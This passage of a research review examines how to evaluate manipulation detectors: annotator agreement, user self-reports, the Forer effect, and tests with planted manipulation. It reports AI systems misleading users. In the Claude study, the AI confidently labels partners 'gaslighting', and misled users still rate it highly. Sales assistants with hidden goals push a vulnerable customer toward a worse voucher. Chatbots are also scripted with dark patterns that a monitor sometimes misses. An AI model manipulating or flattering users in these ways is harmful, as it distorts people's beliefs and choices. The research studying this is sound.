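| Khanna and colleagues | 5 students, all five per dialogue | 220 reality-show dialogues | 0.429 across 12 labels |
| Gao and colleagues | 12 students, three per dialogue | 5,000 web-video dialogues | 0.52 on whether there is manipulation |
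| Szczęsny and colleagues | 25 people from five groups, five per text | 1,021 AI-written texts | 0.414 on how clearly influence is present |

Khanna and colleagues calculated the 0.429 over 11 tactics plus "not manipulative", and their annotators could choose several labels at once, so the figure isn't evidence that reality television is harder to judge than film. Agreement on particular tactics was often poor. On average, fewer than two of the five annotators agreed on conversations labelled "accusation" or "feigning innocence". The final label was whichever got the most votes, so two votes could be enough.

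IMPACTeen's annotators were psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and teenagers aged 18 or 19. Their agreement was 0.914 on whether the person gave in, 0.303 on how openly the influencer's intention showed, and only 0.143 on how serious the consequences would be. The first figure overstates agreement because it leaves out about 2,000 answers of "hard to assess". The low figures may partly reflect the mix of texts, since all but 64 of the 1,021 contained influence. The ordering still makes sense, because a dialogue often shows whether someone gave in but seldom shows what happened to them afterwards.

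In one text, a mother tells her son Kuba not to wear ripped jeans to school. A teenager found four techniques in it and a communication expert found three, but they shared only two, "anticipatory regret" and "that's how we do it here". The expert's third was "everyone knows it", which the accompanying comment attributed to Kuba, who had said that everyone wears ripped jeans. The two annotators disagreed partly because they were labelling different speakers.

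Annotators also disagree with themselves. In the companion study *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), the same 25 people each labeled 30 texts, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again. On average, they kept only 65% of their technique labels the second time. They kept "show disappointment" 75% of the time and "liking" 41%. They became more confident between the two rounds, but their agreement with one another barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale similar to kappa. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that annotators' labels are right.

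### A test that selects for agreement

To find capable annotators, Gao and colleagues gave applicants 100 dialogues from MentalManip's unanimous version and kept only those who matched at least 85% of its labels. This is a reasonable way to get annotators who apply MentalManip's definition consistently, but using the new bank to confirm that MentalManip's labels were right would be circular.

Suppose a family therapist applies to be an annotator. The students labeled about 69 of the 100 test dialogues "manipulative", and she thinks 17 of those labels are wrong. She agrees with the other 83 labels, so she scores 83% and Gao and colleagues reject her, even if she is right about all 17. An applicant who shares the students' mistakes passes. The new bank can't reveal those mistakes because the test excludes the people most likely to notice them.

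MentalManip's influence begins even earlier. Gao and colleagues used its key phrases, along with a language model, to select likely dialogues from 102,000 candidates, although they added some that neither method had flagged. Khanna and colleagues adopted its 11 tactics with nearly the same definitions. The three banks are therefore not independent evidence, since two of them draw on MentalManip.

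The screening didn't even produce strong agreement. The 12 applicants who passed were unanimous on 67% of the new dialogues, compared with 73% for MentalManip. Passing a test on clear scenes from films evidently didn't ensure that they would interpret ordinary speech the same way.

### What agreement proves

If every dialogue either is or isn't manipulative, then when two annotators disagree, one of them must be wrong. Pairs of annotators in MentalManip disagreed on about 18% of dialogues, so on that assumption their average error rate was at least 9%. High agreement wouldn't show that the error rate was low, because annotators can all make the same mistake.

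Annotators are especially likely to agree on a wrong label when they all lack the same information. Suppose Ben texts Nora "I'll be on my own again" after she forgot her promise to spend the evening with him. Every annotator who doesn't know about the promise might label the message guilt-tripping, and their kappa would be excellent. That agreement would show that trained readers interpret the message the same way, but not whether Ben meant it as guilt-tripping or whether it worked on Nora.

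In *DECOR* (2026), a study of deception by AI systems, two experts labelled 600 scenarios with kappas of 0.870 for the system's reasoning and 0.836 for its replies. The paper concludes that this agreement supports the "quality and objectivity" of its labels. The experts had some evidence of intention because they could read the system's reasoning, but two specialists who apply the same theory of deception would agree even if the theory were wrong. For *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), two graduate students relabelled 100 examples that AI agents had labelled. The paper more cautiously describes this check as a test of "label reproducibility".

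Experts can also misjudge how users perceive manipulation. In *How Well Do Experts Understand End-Users' Perceptions of Manipulative Patterns?*, Keleher, Westin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 27 experts on manipulative design and 115 ordinary users, and analysed responses to 16 screenshots of websites and apps. Users rated each screen on ten scales, such as honest to deceitful, and the experts had to predict those ratings.

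The experts' predictions of how users would rate the screens were significantly too negative for 11 of the 16 screens. One screen left it unclear whether "Continue" or "Cancel" would end a membership. Users gave it a median total score of 16 on a scale from 10 (most positive) to 60 (most negative), while the experts' median prediction was 35. Keleher and colleagues conclude that experts overestimate how well users notice manipulation. Only seven to nine experts judged each screen, and a favourable rating doesn't prove that a user missed the trick, since some people notice and don't mind. The results do show that knowing a tactic well is a poor guide to what another person will think of it.

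When asked whether they thought each screen was manipulative, the experts differed significantly from the users on only two screens. More than half of the experts rejected an example that the research literature treats as explicit, in which a shop lists similar products in different units so that customers can't easily compare prices. Keleher and colleagues say that their classification of the screens has no absolute "correct" response, but their summary reports how often people "correctly" identified them.

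### What expert labels are good for

These objections don't count against expert labels when a tool is meant only to find tactics. Saying that a message contains a tactic then means roughly that an expert would label it that way, much as a foul is roughly what a referee would call a foul under the rules. This defence is weaker when the definition of a tactic refers to a motive or a benefit, and it fails if the tool's output is meant to show that Ben manipulated Nora in some sense beyond using a tactic.

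Some evidence suggests that expertise helps with this narrower task. In the study by Markiewicz and colleagues, psychologists and communication experts were more consistent with their own earlier labels than the other annotators were with theirs (0.51 against 0.39), and they also agreed more with one another. Tactics that involve a specific action, such as making a large request before a smaller one, were among the most consistently labelled.

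### Clinicians, survivors and crowd workers

Clinicians can disagree with one another even though they know what abuse can do to people. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same rubric, but their inter-rater reliability was between 0.087 and 0.295, where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a usual minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each explained a consistent approach. One put safety first, one cared most about keeping the person engaged, and one emphasised cultural background.

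Other clinicians have agreed more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated how safely a chatbot handled suicide risk in each of 90 simulated conversations, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.77. In an earlier round of the same project, reported in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians' ratings matched only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question. The two measures aren't equivalent, but the later result suggests that the psychiatrists' disagreement isn't inevitable. It may depend on the rubric, the cases and the choice of raters.

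Survivors may recognise things that clinicians miss. A woman whose former partner punished every evening out with days of silence might read Ben's "it's fine" as a warning. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) uses this idea to collect ambiguous posts that someone who has been targeted would plausibly understand differently, "not merely more sensitively". *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) reviewed 63 datasets and found none with systematic information on whether annotators had been targets of abuse.

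Some newer projects recruit from the affected group. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of online violence against women, employed only women as annotators and trained them to cope with distressing material, but an expert decided the label when they disagreed. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting annotation, gives an example that goes further, in which researchers recruit people who have experienced online harassment, then drop anyone who doesn't apply the label "toxic" to tweets the researchers consider unambiguously toxic. A survivor who disagreed with the researchers about those tweets would be excluded, as the therapist was.

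People in a targeted group sometimes see less harm in content about them than outsiders do. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated content about Asians as less toxic. Crowd workers can also err towards caution. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites research in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after training. If amateurs also over-label manipulation, a bank labelled by students will make a careful detector appear to miss cases.

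This evidence concerns toxic language, where the insult is usually in the text. For messages like Ben's, the choice of annotators should depend on the claim being tested. Crowd workers can show how ordinary readers understand a message, and survivors can point out meanings others overlook. Clinicians are better placed to judge risk, provided they have more than a transcript.

### Keeping the disagreement

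A label produced by majority vote or averaging doesn't show what kind of disagreement lay behind it. If three psychiatrists rate a reply 1, 3 and 5, the average is 3, the same as if all three had rated it 3. A model trained on such averages may learn a position that no psychiatrist holds. Jafari and colleagues call these averages "arithmetic compromises" and recommend that developers preserve the individual ratings.

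The objection is that some disagreement is just error, such as a tired annotator clicking the wrong box, and isn't worth preserving. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that repeated labelling can help separate these errors from real minority views. An annotator who gives the same unusual answer three weeks later probably means it, while one who changes it may have been guessing. Only 65% of labels stayed the same in a second round, so there is a lot of guessing to remove.

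Szczęsny and colleagues release every individual label alongside the final ones, so that others can decide how to combine them. A developer could use data like these to make Nora's 82% mean that about 82 of 100 trained readers would call the message guilt-tripping. An evaluator could test that by showing the message to new readers. Nora would also learn that some sensible people see nothing wrong with what Ben wrote, which a majority vote would hide.

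### Why a bank cannot score the detector built from it

The simplest mistake is to test a detector on examples already in its bank. A program that matches new cases to stored ones will find each example, return its label and score 100%. Developers avoid this by setting some examples aside for testing, as Wang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues did, but those examples still come from the same annotators, definition and search as the rest. MentalManip's 4,000 dialogues come from at most 617 films, so a random split will often put scenes from the same film in both parts.

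A detector that shares its annotators' errors can outrank a more accurate one. Suppose annotators mislabel ten messages in a test set of 100 because they mistake sadness for guilt-tripping. A detector trained on their other labels learns to make the same mistake and scores 100%, although it is right about only 90 messages. A perfect detector scores 90%, so a developer comparing scores will choose the worse detector.

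Results from Gao and colleagues show how hard such a score is to interpret. On the unanimous part of their new bank, a small model trained on the bank's own examples matched 81% of the test labels. GPT-5 Chat, a far larger model without that training, matched 71%, barely above the 70% that always answering "manipulative" would score. The small model may have become better at recognising manipulation. It may also have learned how these 12 students apply the label, which is information GPT-5 Chat did not have.

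To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator needs messages from a different source, labelled by annotators who had no part in making the bank and didn't have to agree with it to be hired. If the small model keeps its lead on those messages and labels, it has learned something that other readers recognise.

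## What users can and cannot report about their own manipulation

A developer can also test the tool by asking Nora whether the result was right. Annotators and experts judge a conversation from the outside, while she has lived with Ben for two years. Asking users is also inexpensive, since a developer can put a thumbs-up button under every result. If 90% of users press it, the developer can advertise 90% accuracy, but whether the figure measures accuracy depends on what users mean by a thumbs-up.

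### Three statements behind one thumbs-up

Nora might mean "I felt manipulated", "I was manipulated" or "this result fits my experience". People can agree with one of these statements and reject another. For example, a man whose colleague has flattered him for months to get his vote may have felt pleased rather than manipulated.

Users are the authority on their own feelings. If a user felt cornered when she read the message "I'll be on my own again", an expert can't prove her wrong by showing that the message is harmless. But she can misremember the feeling, or call it "manipulated" now when she would have said "annoyed" at the time.

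"I was manipulated" is also a claim about Ben, or about why Nora did what she did. Nora is a valuable witness because she knows his tone of voice, what he had promised and how he behaved after her last evening out. But she can't observe his intentions, and she can't compare what she did with what she would have done if he had written something else.

A user who says "This result fits my experience" is judging the tool's text. Only the user can say whether the text seems to fit them, but they have no way of knowing whether it would seem to fit someone else equally well.

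### What makes people feel manipulated

Gray, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *End User Accounts of Dark Patterns as Felt Manipulation*, asked 169 people, most of them in China or the United States, about a time when an app or website had made them feel manipulated. General distrust of a product came up 103 times in the answers, worries about personal information 72 times, and a specific manipulative trick only 28 times. Some people said bugs or glitches had made them feel manipulated. Glitches are unintentional, so these people could have reported their feelings accurately but been wrong about the cause.

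People also miss manipulation while it is happening. One participant, whom the researchers call Amy, bought a face cream through a Facebook post and noticed nothing odd. She later found that the seller had signed her up for repeat orders, which cost her money and took time to cancel. If a researcher had interviewed her the day she bought the cream, she would have reported no manipulation. Of the 208 answers that Gray and colleagues sorted by when suspicion arose, 24 described a first impression and another 24 described a bad result after using the product.

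The wording of the question matters too. Sánchez Chamorro (2025), in *Resisting the "Matrix"*, interviewed 19 young people at risk of social exclusion in Spain. They generally denied that online platforms influenced them, but when she asked whether they spent more time or money online than they intended, all of them said yes. Few people would say no to that, and a yes doesn't prove that a platform manipulated them. The contrast mainly shows that they understood "influence" to mean scams and social media influencers. She also showed them an advertisement disguised as a news article, and none of them realised it was an advertisement, which is harder to explain by wording.

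Many of her participants blamed themselves for falling for such tricks, and people who blame themselves may keep quiet. Sánchez Chamorro and Lallemand describe a teenager who would be missing from a count of complaints because he blamed himself. He said he had "failed" to close a pop-up whose close button was hidden, and he planned to pay more attention next time.

### The limits of introspection

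If Nora says "I stayed in because of Ben's message", she is naming a cause. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. Some people didn't notice what influenced them, some didn't notice that their response had changed, and some failed to connect the two. Nora may have overlooked that Ben mentions being alone mostly on Fridays. She may not have noticed that she sees her friends half as often as she did a year ago. Or she may know both facts but never have connected them.

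Critics replied that people do have access to some causes of their behaviour. A reanalysis of one of the experiments behind the review found evidence of this, and the critics suggested studying when people have access instead of whether they do. Nora is probably right about why she stayed if Ben asked her to and she agreed, but she is less likely to be right about the cause of a gradual change over two years. Influence from a chatbot can be just as hard to notice, and some of the steering in the AI Watchdog experiment worked despite drawing few flags.

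Experiments on "choice blindness" show how convincing a mistaken explanation can be. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment. Participants saw pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three of 15 rounds he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment ended. Some participants justified their choice by citing features that only the face they hadn't chosen had.

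*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* compared people's explanations for choices they had made with their explanations for choices they only believed they had made, and found no significant difference in certainty, emotion, detail or complexity. An evaluator therefore can't tell from how fluent and specific a user's explanation is whether the user knows the real reason for what they did.

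A stranger's face matters much less than a partner, and people notice some swaps more readily than others. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* repeated the experiment in Singapore, where participants noticed 16.9% of the swaps. They noticed more when they had been sure of their choice and after they had caught a first swap. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports signs, including changes in pupil size, that people detect some swaps without mentioning them. Nora's account is therefore worth something, but it can be sincere and detailed and still be wrong about the cause.

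### Why a vague report seems to fit

Nora's tool might add a paragraph about her: "You often doubt your own memory. You want to be fair to other people, but at times you wonder whether you are asking too much." She may find this uncannily accurate. Bertram Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) shows why her reaction is poor evidence that the tool works.

Forer told his introductory psychology class about his questionnaire on hobbies, reading, personal characteristics and secret hopes, and the students asked to take it and receive a personality evaluation. All 39 filled it in, and a week later each received a typed sketch with his or her name on it. Forer had ignored the questionnaires. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book sold at a newsstand. The class had a quiz the day he handed out the sketches, so he could seat the students two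 places apart without making them suspicious.

Before they compared notes, the students rated the questionnaire and the sketch from 0 to 5 and marked each statement true, false or uncertain. Of the 39 students, 38 gave the questionnaire a 4 or a 5, and 34 did the same for the sketch. On average they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements, and 38 accepted the one that said they sometimes seriously doubted whether they had made the right decision. When Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, every hand went up and the class burst out laughing.

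Forer called the mistake "personal validation", meaning testing a description of a person by asking that person whether it is correct. Most of the statements he gave his students were true of most of them. But a statement that is true of nearly everyone, such as "you have two eyes", can't show that a test has detected anything about a particular person.

Agreement with "you often doubt your own memory" can be weak evidence of manipulation. Suppose that 90% of people with a manipulative partner would agree with it, and so would 80% of everyone else. Out of 100 people from each group, 170 would agree, and 90 of those, or 53%, would have a manipulative partner. That is barely better than the 50% that the evaluator started with. A more specific statement, such as "your partner has denied saying something that you have in writing", could be stronger evidence. If 20% of the manipulated group and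 2% of the others agree, 20 of the 22 people who agree, or 91%, have a manipulative partner. However, the specific statement misses 80 of the 100 manipulated people, and a tool built on such statements would get far fewer thumbs-up.

Forer's students also gave little weight to their own objections when they rated the questionnaire. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Across the class, ratings of the questionnaire had no significant relationship to the number of statements a student accepted. Forer concluded that overall ratings mislead more than judgements of single statements, which is a reason not to rely on the thumbs-up button.

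Later research identified conditions that strengthen the effect. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed dozens of studies and reported that people usually rate a general description as more accurate if the researcher says it was written specifically for them. Output from a tool that has just read a month of Nora's messages gives that impression without anyone saying so. People also prefer favourable descriptions. For AI, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that positive responses led users to see made-up predictions as more valid, personal, reliable and useful. "You are being manipulated" may be welcome to someone who has spent a year blaming herself, even though it is bad news.

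One experiment in the review should worry any developer who picks the version of a tool that users rate highest. Students received either general statements, feedback based on their real test scores, or feedback based on the reverse of those scores. They rated the general statements as the most accurate but also the least individual, so they could tell that the statements were vague when asked about it separately. Dickson and Kelly argue that people who accept such statements are not simply gullible, because the statements do fit and people often easily reject specific feedback that is false.

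### How a label changes the account it is checked against

Nora's second test had a flaw that she couldn't have noticed. She typed out the argument with Ben a week after the tool had classified his behaviour as guilt-tripping, and that result may have shaped her account. She may have remembered his complaint about being left alone more clearly than his apology. When the tool detected guilt-tripping again, she took this as confirmation of the first result.

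A researcher can cause this problem just by showing people examples. Sánchez Chamorro and Lallemand showed participants screenshots of manipulative websites and warn that this can prime people, who may then not report what they actually encountered or thought. A checklist of tactics could do the same to Nora, because once she has read "makes you feel guilty for seeing friends", she will look for evenings that match.

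A label may also change the memory itself. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed people a short film and had them answer questions about it. They then secretly altered some of the answers with stickers and asked the participants to justify them. Most participants didn't notice, and most of those later remembered the film as the altered answers described it. They trusted the false information because it seemed to be their own. A tool that rewrites a user's account could have a similar effect. If Nora types "he said he'd be on his own and I felt bad" and the summary reads "he made you feel bad for going out", she may accept the new version as what she wrote.

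But the original memory doesn't always disappear. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants rated how sympathetic they found someone and later saw a false version of their own rating. The vast majority could still give a rating consistent with the original, and those who had missed the change did so as well as those who had caught it. People may find it easier to reproduce a rating of their own liking than a detail from a film. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that someone who goes along with a label has lost her earlier view.

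In hindsight, early events look like warnings. Forer saw something similar in his own class. Three weeks after the experiment, he pretended to have erased the names from the rating sheets and asked the 32 students present to write down their ratings from memory. They now knew that the sketch was a trick. Of the 16 who had given it a 5, eight remembered a lower rating. Forer thought that they were protecting their self-esteem. Ordinary forgetting may explain some of the change, because 5 was the highest rating and could only be misremembered as a lower one, but none of the students who had given a 4 remembered a 5.

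If Nora decides that Ben manipulated her, she may come to believe that she had suspected it all along. If she then tells the tool's developer "I always knew something was wrong, and the tool confirmed it", the developer can't count her earlier suspicion as independent evidence unless she recorded it at the time.

### When a name helps someone see

Defenders of these tools can reply that the tools are meant to change a user's view of the past. Amy was right to reinterpret the face cream offer. According to Gray and colleagues, people often sense that something is "off" but cannot describe it, and naming a practice is an important first step towards awareness.

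The interviews with screenshots partly support this. Young adults who had been nervous and embarrassed when the interviewer asked about online manipulation were relieved to see examples, and recognised almost all of them. Teenagers who saw tricks from shopping sites said they knew them from fast-food kiosks and pirated-film websites. Sánchez Chamorro and Lallemand think the teenagers might never have mentioned these places without the screenshots. Similarly, the word "guilt-tripping" might lead Nora to realise that Ben also says "it's fine" whenever she visits her sister.

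Insight and suggestion feel the same to the user, who says "yes, that's exactly it" in both cases, but they should leave different evidence. If the label helped Nora remember real events, some of those events should appear in records from before she saw the label, such as old texts or a diary, or in something she had told a friend. This evidence can show whether Ben said what she remembers, although it can't establish what he meant.

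An evaluator could also give some users a plausible but wrong label. Suppose two groups of users have messages that fit the definition of guilt-tripping, but one group is given the label "guilt-tripping" and the other "flattery". If both groups recall equally many incidents that match their label, and records support those incidents equally often, the correct label was no more helpful than the wrong one. If the group given "guilt-tripping" recalls more incidents that records support, the correct label helped.

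Testing users on new examples can also show whether learning the term "guilt trip" helps them recognize one. Suppose that before learning the term, users pick out 50 of 100 clear guilt trips and wrongly pick 10 of 100 honest messages from lonely people. If they afterwards pick out 80 guilt trips and still only 10 honest messages, they have learned to recognize guilt trips they used to miss. If they pick out 80 guilt trips and 40 honest messages, they have mostly become quicker to suspect manipulation. Users might say just as enthusiastically in both cases that the term was helpful.

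### Approval in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and their study shows what approval can look like when a conversation may have misled the user. They count people as disempowered if they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't true to their own values, or act against those values. A conversation has the *potential* for disempowerment if it could push someone in that direction. To find *actual* disempowerment, they looked for signs in what users wrote, such as regret about sending a message Claude had drafted, or actions based on a false belief.

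They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They believe the true rates are higher, because someone who regrets following advice may never come back to say so, and someone who still believes a falsehood sees nothing to regret. Their inference is reasonable as long as the classifier rarely raises false alarms.

A tool like Nora's could itself be counted in these figures. One pattern the researchers flagged was that users asked "is this manipulation" and the AI confidently labeled their partners "gaslighting" or "narcissistic" and told them to leave. Potential reality distortion was most often about what other people were thinking.

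To measure user approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This held for all three kinds: distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. Conversations with signs of *actual* reality distortion also got an above-average share. Some of the phrases that marked users as having adopted a false belief, such as "you've opened my eyes" and "this makes so much sense", could also be read as praise.

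Approval was well below average in conversations with signs of actual action distortion. But regret was one of those signs, so the low ratings follow partly from how the researchers identified these cases. Users also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply to the same message. People who talk about their relationships may give more generous ratings than people who want help with code, although the researchers say the pattern was consistent across subjects. The results show that users can rate a conversation highly even when it misled them, so approval can't be used as a measure of accuracy, but they don't prove that misleading people makes them happier.

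These findings depend on the classifier, and the evidence for its accuracy is thin. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. The classifier matched 74% exactly and came within one level on 96%. The 74% is more informative, since a program could do well on the looser measure by always answering "mild", although the researchers made that harder by including extra conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe. With only one labeller, we don't know how often a second person would have disagreed, and 350 ratings of 50 conversations contain less information than ratings of 350 different ones. The check on actual disempowerment was weaker still, because the researchers adjusted the instructions until the classifier agreed with them on a handful of examples.

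### Taking the account first

The simplest improvement is to ask Nora for her account before she sees any result. She would write down what Ben said, what she did, how she felt and what else might explain what happened, and the evaluator would store this version so that later ones can't replace it. She should write it as soon as possible after the event, because experiments on thinking aloud have found that people who describe their thoughts only after a task forget or invent a good deal.

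The order of the questions matters. When Sánchez Chamorro interviewed her 19 participants about their past, she asked about bad experiences online in general, then about times they had felt deceived, then about times they had felt manipulated, and only then showed them screenshots of manipulative designs. But at the start of the session they had used two websites containing such designs and answered questions about them, which may have influenced what they recalled. An evaluator could ask the questions in the same order without the websites, and would then know which incidents Nora had raised before anyone used the word "manipulated".

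Recording a user's account before they see the tool's label keeps the label from influencing it, but the account may still reflect earlier influences. Nora may have read a dozen articles about gaslighting, or talked to a friend who can't stand Ben. The evaluator should ask about these too.

### Swapping the reports

Forer could show that a general text gets high ratings, but not whether a real evaluation would have got higher ones, because none of his students received one. An evaluator can fill this gap with a randomised experiment:

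1. Participants hand in their messages and write their own accounts.
2. The tool writes a report on each participant.
3. The evaluator removes names, quotations and other details that would give away whose report it is.
4. Chance decides whether each participant receives their own report or a stranger's.
5. Participants rate how well each statement fits them, without knowing whose report they have.

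Only the difference between the two groups' ratings counts as evidence for the tool. If people give their own reports an average of 4.3 out of 5 and strangers' reports 4.1, nearly all of the 4.3 would have been there without any information about them. If the ratings varied as much as those in Forer's class, the evaluator would need about 220 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

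Some participants rate a stranger's report instead of their own, and the choice of stranger determines what the experiment tests. Suppose the tool has flagged Nora's messages for guilt-tripping. If she receives the report of someone with the same flag, the experiment tests whether the details in her own report are specific to her. If she receives a report that found no manipulation, it tests whether users can tell the right verdict from the wrong one. Because a wrong verdict can do harm, researchers should tell participants in advance that they may receive someone else's report, and tell them whose they received as soon as they have rated it.

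A tool can do well in this experiment just by repeating what the user wrote. If Nora writes that she feels guilty about seeing her friends, a report that repeats this will fit her better than a stranger's report would. The evaluator should therefore look separately at statements about things she didn't mention, such as "he brings up past favours when you disagree". If her own report fits her better on those too, the tool has inferred something from the messages.

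Even then, the tool may have picked up Nora's suspicion rather than Ben's behaviour. If she already believes that he manipulates her and writes accordingly, a report that agrees will seem to fit. Skepticality's *A Collection of Strange Beliefs, Amusing Deceptions, and Dangerous Delusions* makes a similar point about Barry Beyerstein's proposed test for pseudoscientific character readings. That test also relies on people's own sense of fit, so it can protect them against fooling themselves but can't establish that a reading is accurate. If a tool fails the swap, there is no basis for claiming that its reports reflect anything about its users in particular. Passing shows that the reports contain information about the users, though not necessarily about manipulation.

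### Asking again, and asking someone else

The worst time to ask users for their opinion of a result is probably when it first appears. In the Singapore experiment, people who explained a choice they hadn't made came to like the false choice more, but the shift lasted only minutes and was gone when the researchers tested them again days or weeks later. An evaluator could ask Nora the same questions before she sees the result, right after, and six weeks later.

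A user's later view of her partner isn't necessarily more accurate than her earlier one, as the memories of Forer's students show. People also change their minds about their partners without an app. The evaluator therefore needs a second group, chosen at random, who answer the same questions but get their results only at the end. Suppose that 40% of each group say at the start that their partner manipulates them. Six weeks later, the figure is 60% among those who saw their results and 50% among those who didn't. Seeing the results then accounts for ten points of the rise, and the other ten would have happened anyway. This comparison shows how much the tool changes what people say, but not whether they were right before or after.

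Another person can check some of the facts. Nora's sister may know how often Nora cancelled plans this spring and whether Ben rang during dinner. She should answer before either of them sees the result, and the questions should be about things she witnessed. If she knows about the relationship only from Nora's phone calls, her agreement adds little evidence because she is repeating Nora's account.

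A friend could also try to pick Nora's report out of five anonymous ones, where guessing would succeed one time in five. Forer notes that matching tests like this had supported trained clinicians' interpretations of some personality tests, but not the claims of handwriting analysts whose methods had no fixed standard.

Ben is the only other person who was there for all of it. He can report what he meant, but he has an obvious reason to deny manipulating Nora, and he may not know his own motives any better than she knows why she stayed at home. Contacting him could also put her in danger if he is abusive. Most evaluators will have to work without his account, so they will have the least evidence about his intentions.

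## Testing detectors on manipulation planted by researchers

Planted manipulation is manipulation that researchers put into a conversation so that they know where it is. Because they can't directly observe what a user has experienced, they set up a chatbot whose purpose they chose. They schedule where the manipulation should occur, run the detector and compare its flags with the schedule.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, did this with sales assistants. In one of their 540 scenarios, a customer says they are very short of money and asks an airline's assistant to help them choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers gave it a hidden goal of promoting the voucher, it recommended the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now". Unlike in Ben's case, there is no doubt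 about what this assistant was trying to do, because the researchers gave it the goal.

### From the script to the choice

A schedule records what the researchers asked the chatbot to do. The chatbot may not have done it, the participant may not have noticed it, and it may not have changed what the participant did. A detector that reads text should be scored on what the chatbot wrote, which can differ greatly from its instructions. Given an open instruction to sell, the Gemini models that Jiang and colleagues tested pushed the chosen option in 86% to 91% of replies, while GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2%. If an evaluator labelled every reply by its instructions, a detector that correctly did not flag GPT-6.1-sol's honest advice would appear to miss nearly all the manipulation.

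The schedule can also mislabel cases meant to be free of manipulation. Nine open-source models in the same study pushed the option in 14% of replies even when they had no sales goal. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write whole conversations between a chatbot and a user. Human judges saw manipulation in 84% of the conversations where the chatbot was told to manipulate, 10% where it was told to help, and 75% where it was told only to persuade. The "persuade" conversations would therefore be poor examples of either manipulation or its absence.

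Someone has to check what the chatbot wrote, which brings back the labelling problems that planting was meant to avoid. Jiang and colleagues had two language models label every reply, and two people checked 300 of them. Smith and colleagues took their labels from the plan that their AI adviser made before each reply. Such a plan is closer to the text than a schedule is, but the reply may still differ from it.

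### AI Watchdog, turn by turn

The AI Watchdog experiment measured all four things. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 people to use a chatbot to plan a week in Paris (15 turns) and then to research a presentation on social media (13 turns). Ten of the 28 turns contained a scripted dark pattern, which a language model worded live so that it could respond to each person. After each of these ten turns, the participant had to make a decision. In one case, the chatbot described Hotel A warmly and Hotel B in a single plain sentence, although Hotel A had lower ratings and cost more. Choosing Hotel A counted as following the chatbot.

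Two researchers read 150 of the turns blind, 51 of them scripted to contain manipulation and 99 neutral. Each confirmed manipulation in 45 of the scripted turns, and 40 of these were the same, so only one scripted turn was confirmed by neither. Each also flagged two neutral turns, and their overall agreement rate implies that these were four different turns. This suggests that the neutral turns were largely free of manipulation, though both readers had designed the study.

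The monitor agreed with the script on 92% of turns when the team selected it, but on only about 80% during the experiment. The coders' results help explain the 80%. If 12% of scripted turns contained no manipulation, each participant saw about 1.2 such turns among the ten. Even a perfect monitor would therefore have had 1.2 apparent misses when scored against the script, and the real monitor had 1.3. Most of its apparent misses could be turns where the chatbot failed to manipulate, although the monitor may also have flagged some of those turns and missed some real manipulation.

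The monitor's false alarms are harder to excuse. At the coders' rate of 2%, about 0.4 of the 18 neutral turns each participant saw would be flagged, but the monitor flagged 4.4. Scoring it against the coders' labels on the same 150 turns would be a better test of its accuracy, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues leave comparison with human labels to future work.

Participants could click a flag on any message they thought contained a dark pattern. The table shows the average share of planted turns they flagged and how often they chose what the chatbot favoured. Each group had 30 people.

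| Group | Planted turns flagged | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Immediate warnings | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Immediate warnings that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

The median flagging rate was 0% in every group, and 120 of the 150 people flagged no planted turns. They may have noticed more than they flagged, because clicking was optional and people who had just seen the dog bark had little reason to report the same message. Still, if a developer had used these flags as the reference standard, about 94% of the planted turns would have counted as non-manipulative.

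Only one kind of help, immediate warnings that people could dismiss, clearly reduced how often they followed the chatbot, from 71.7% to 53.7%. In the hotel decision, half of the group without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of the group with these warnings.

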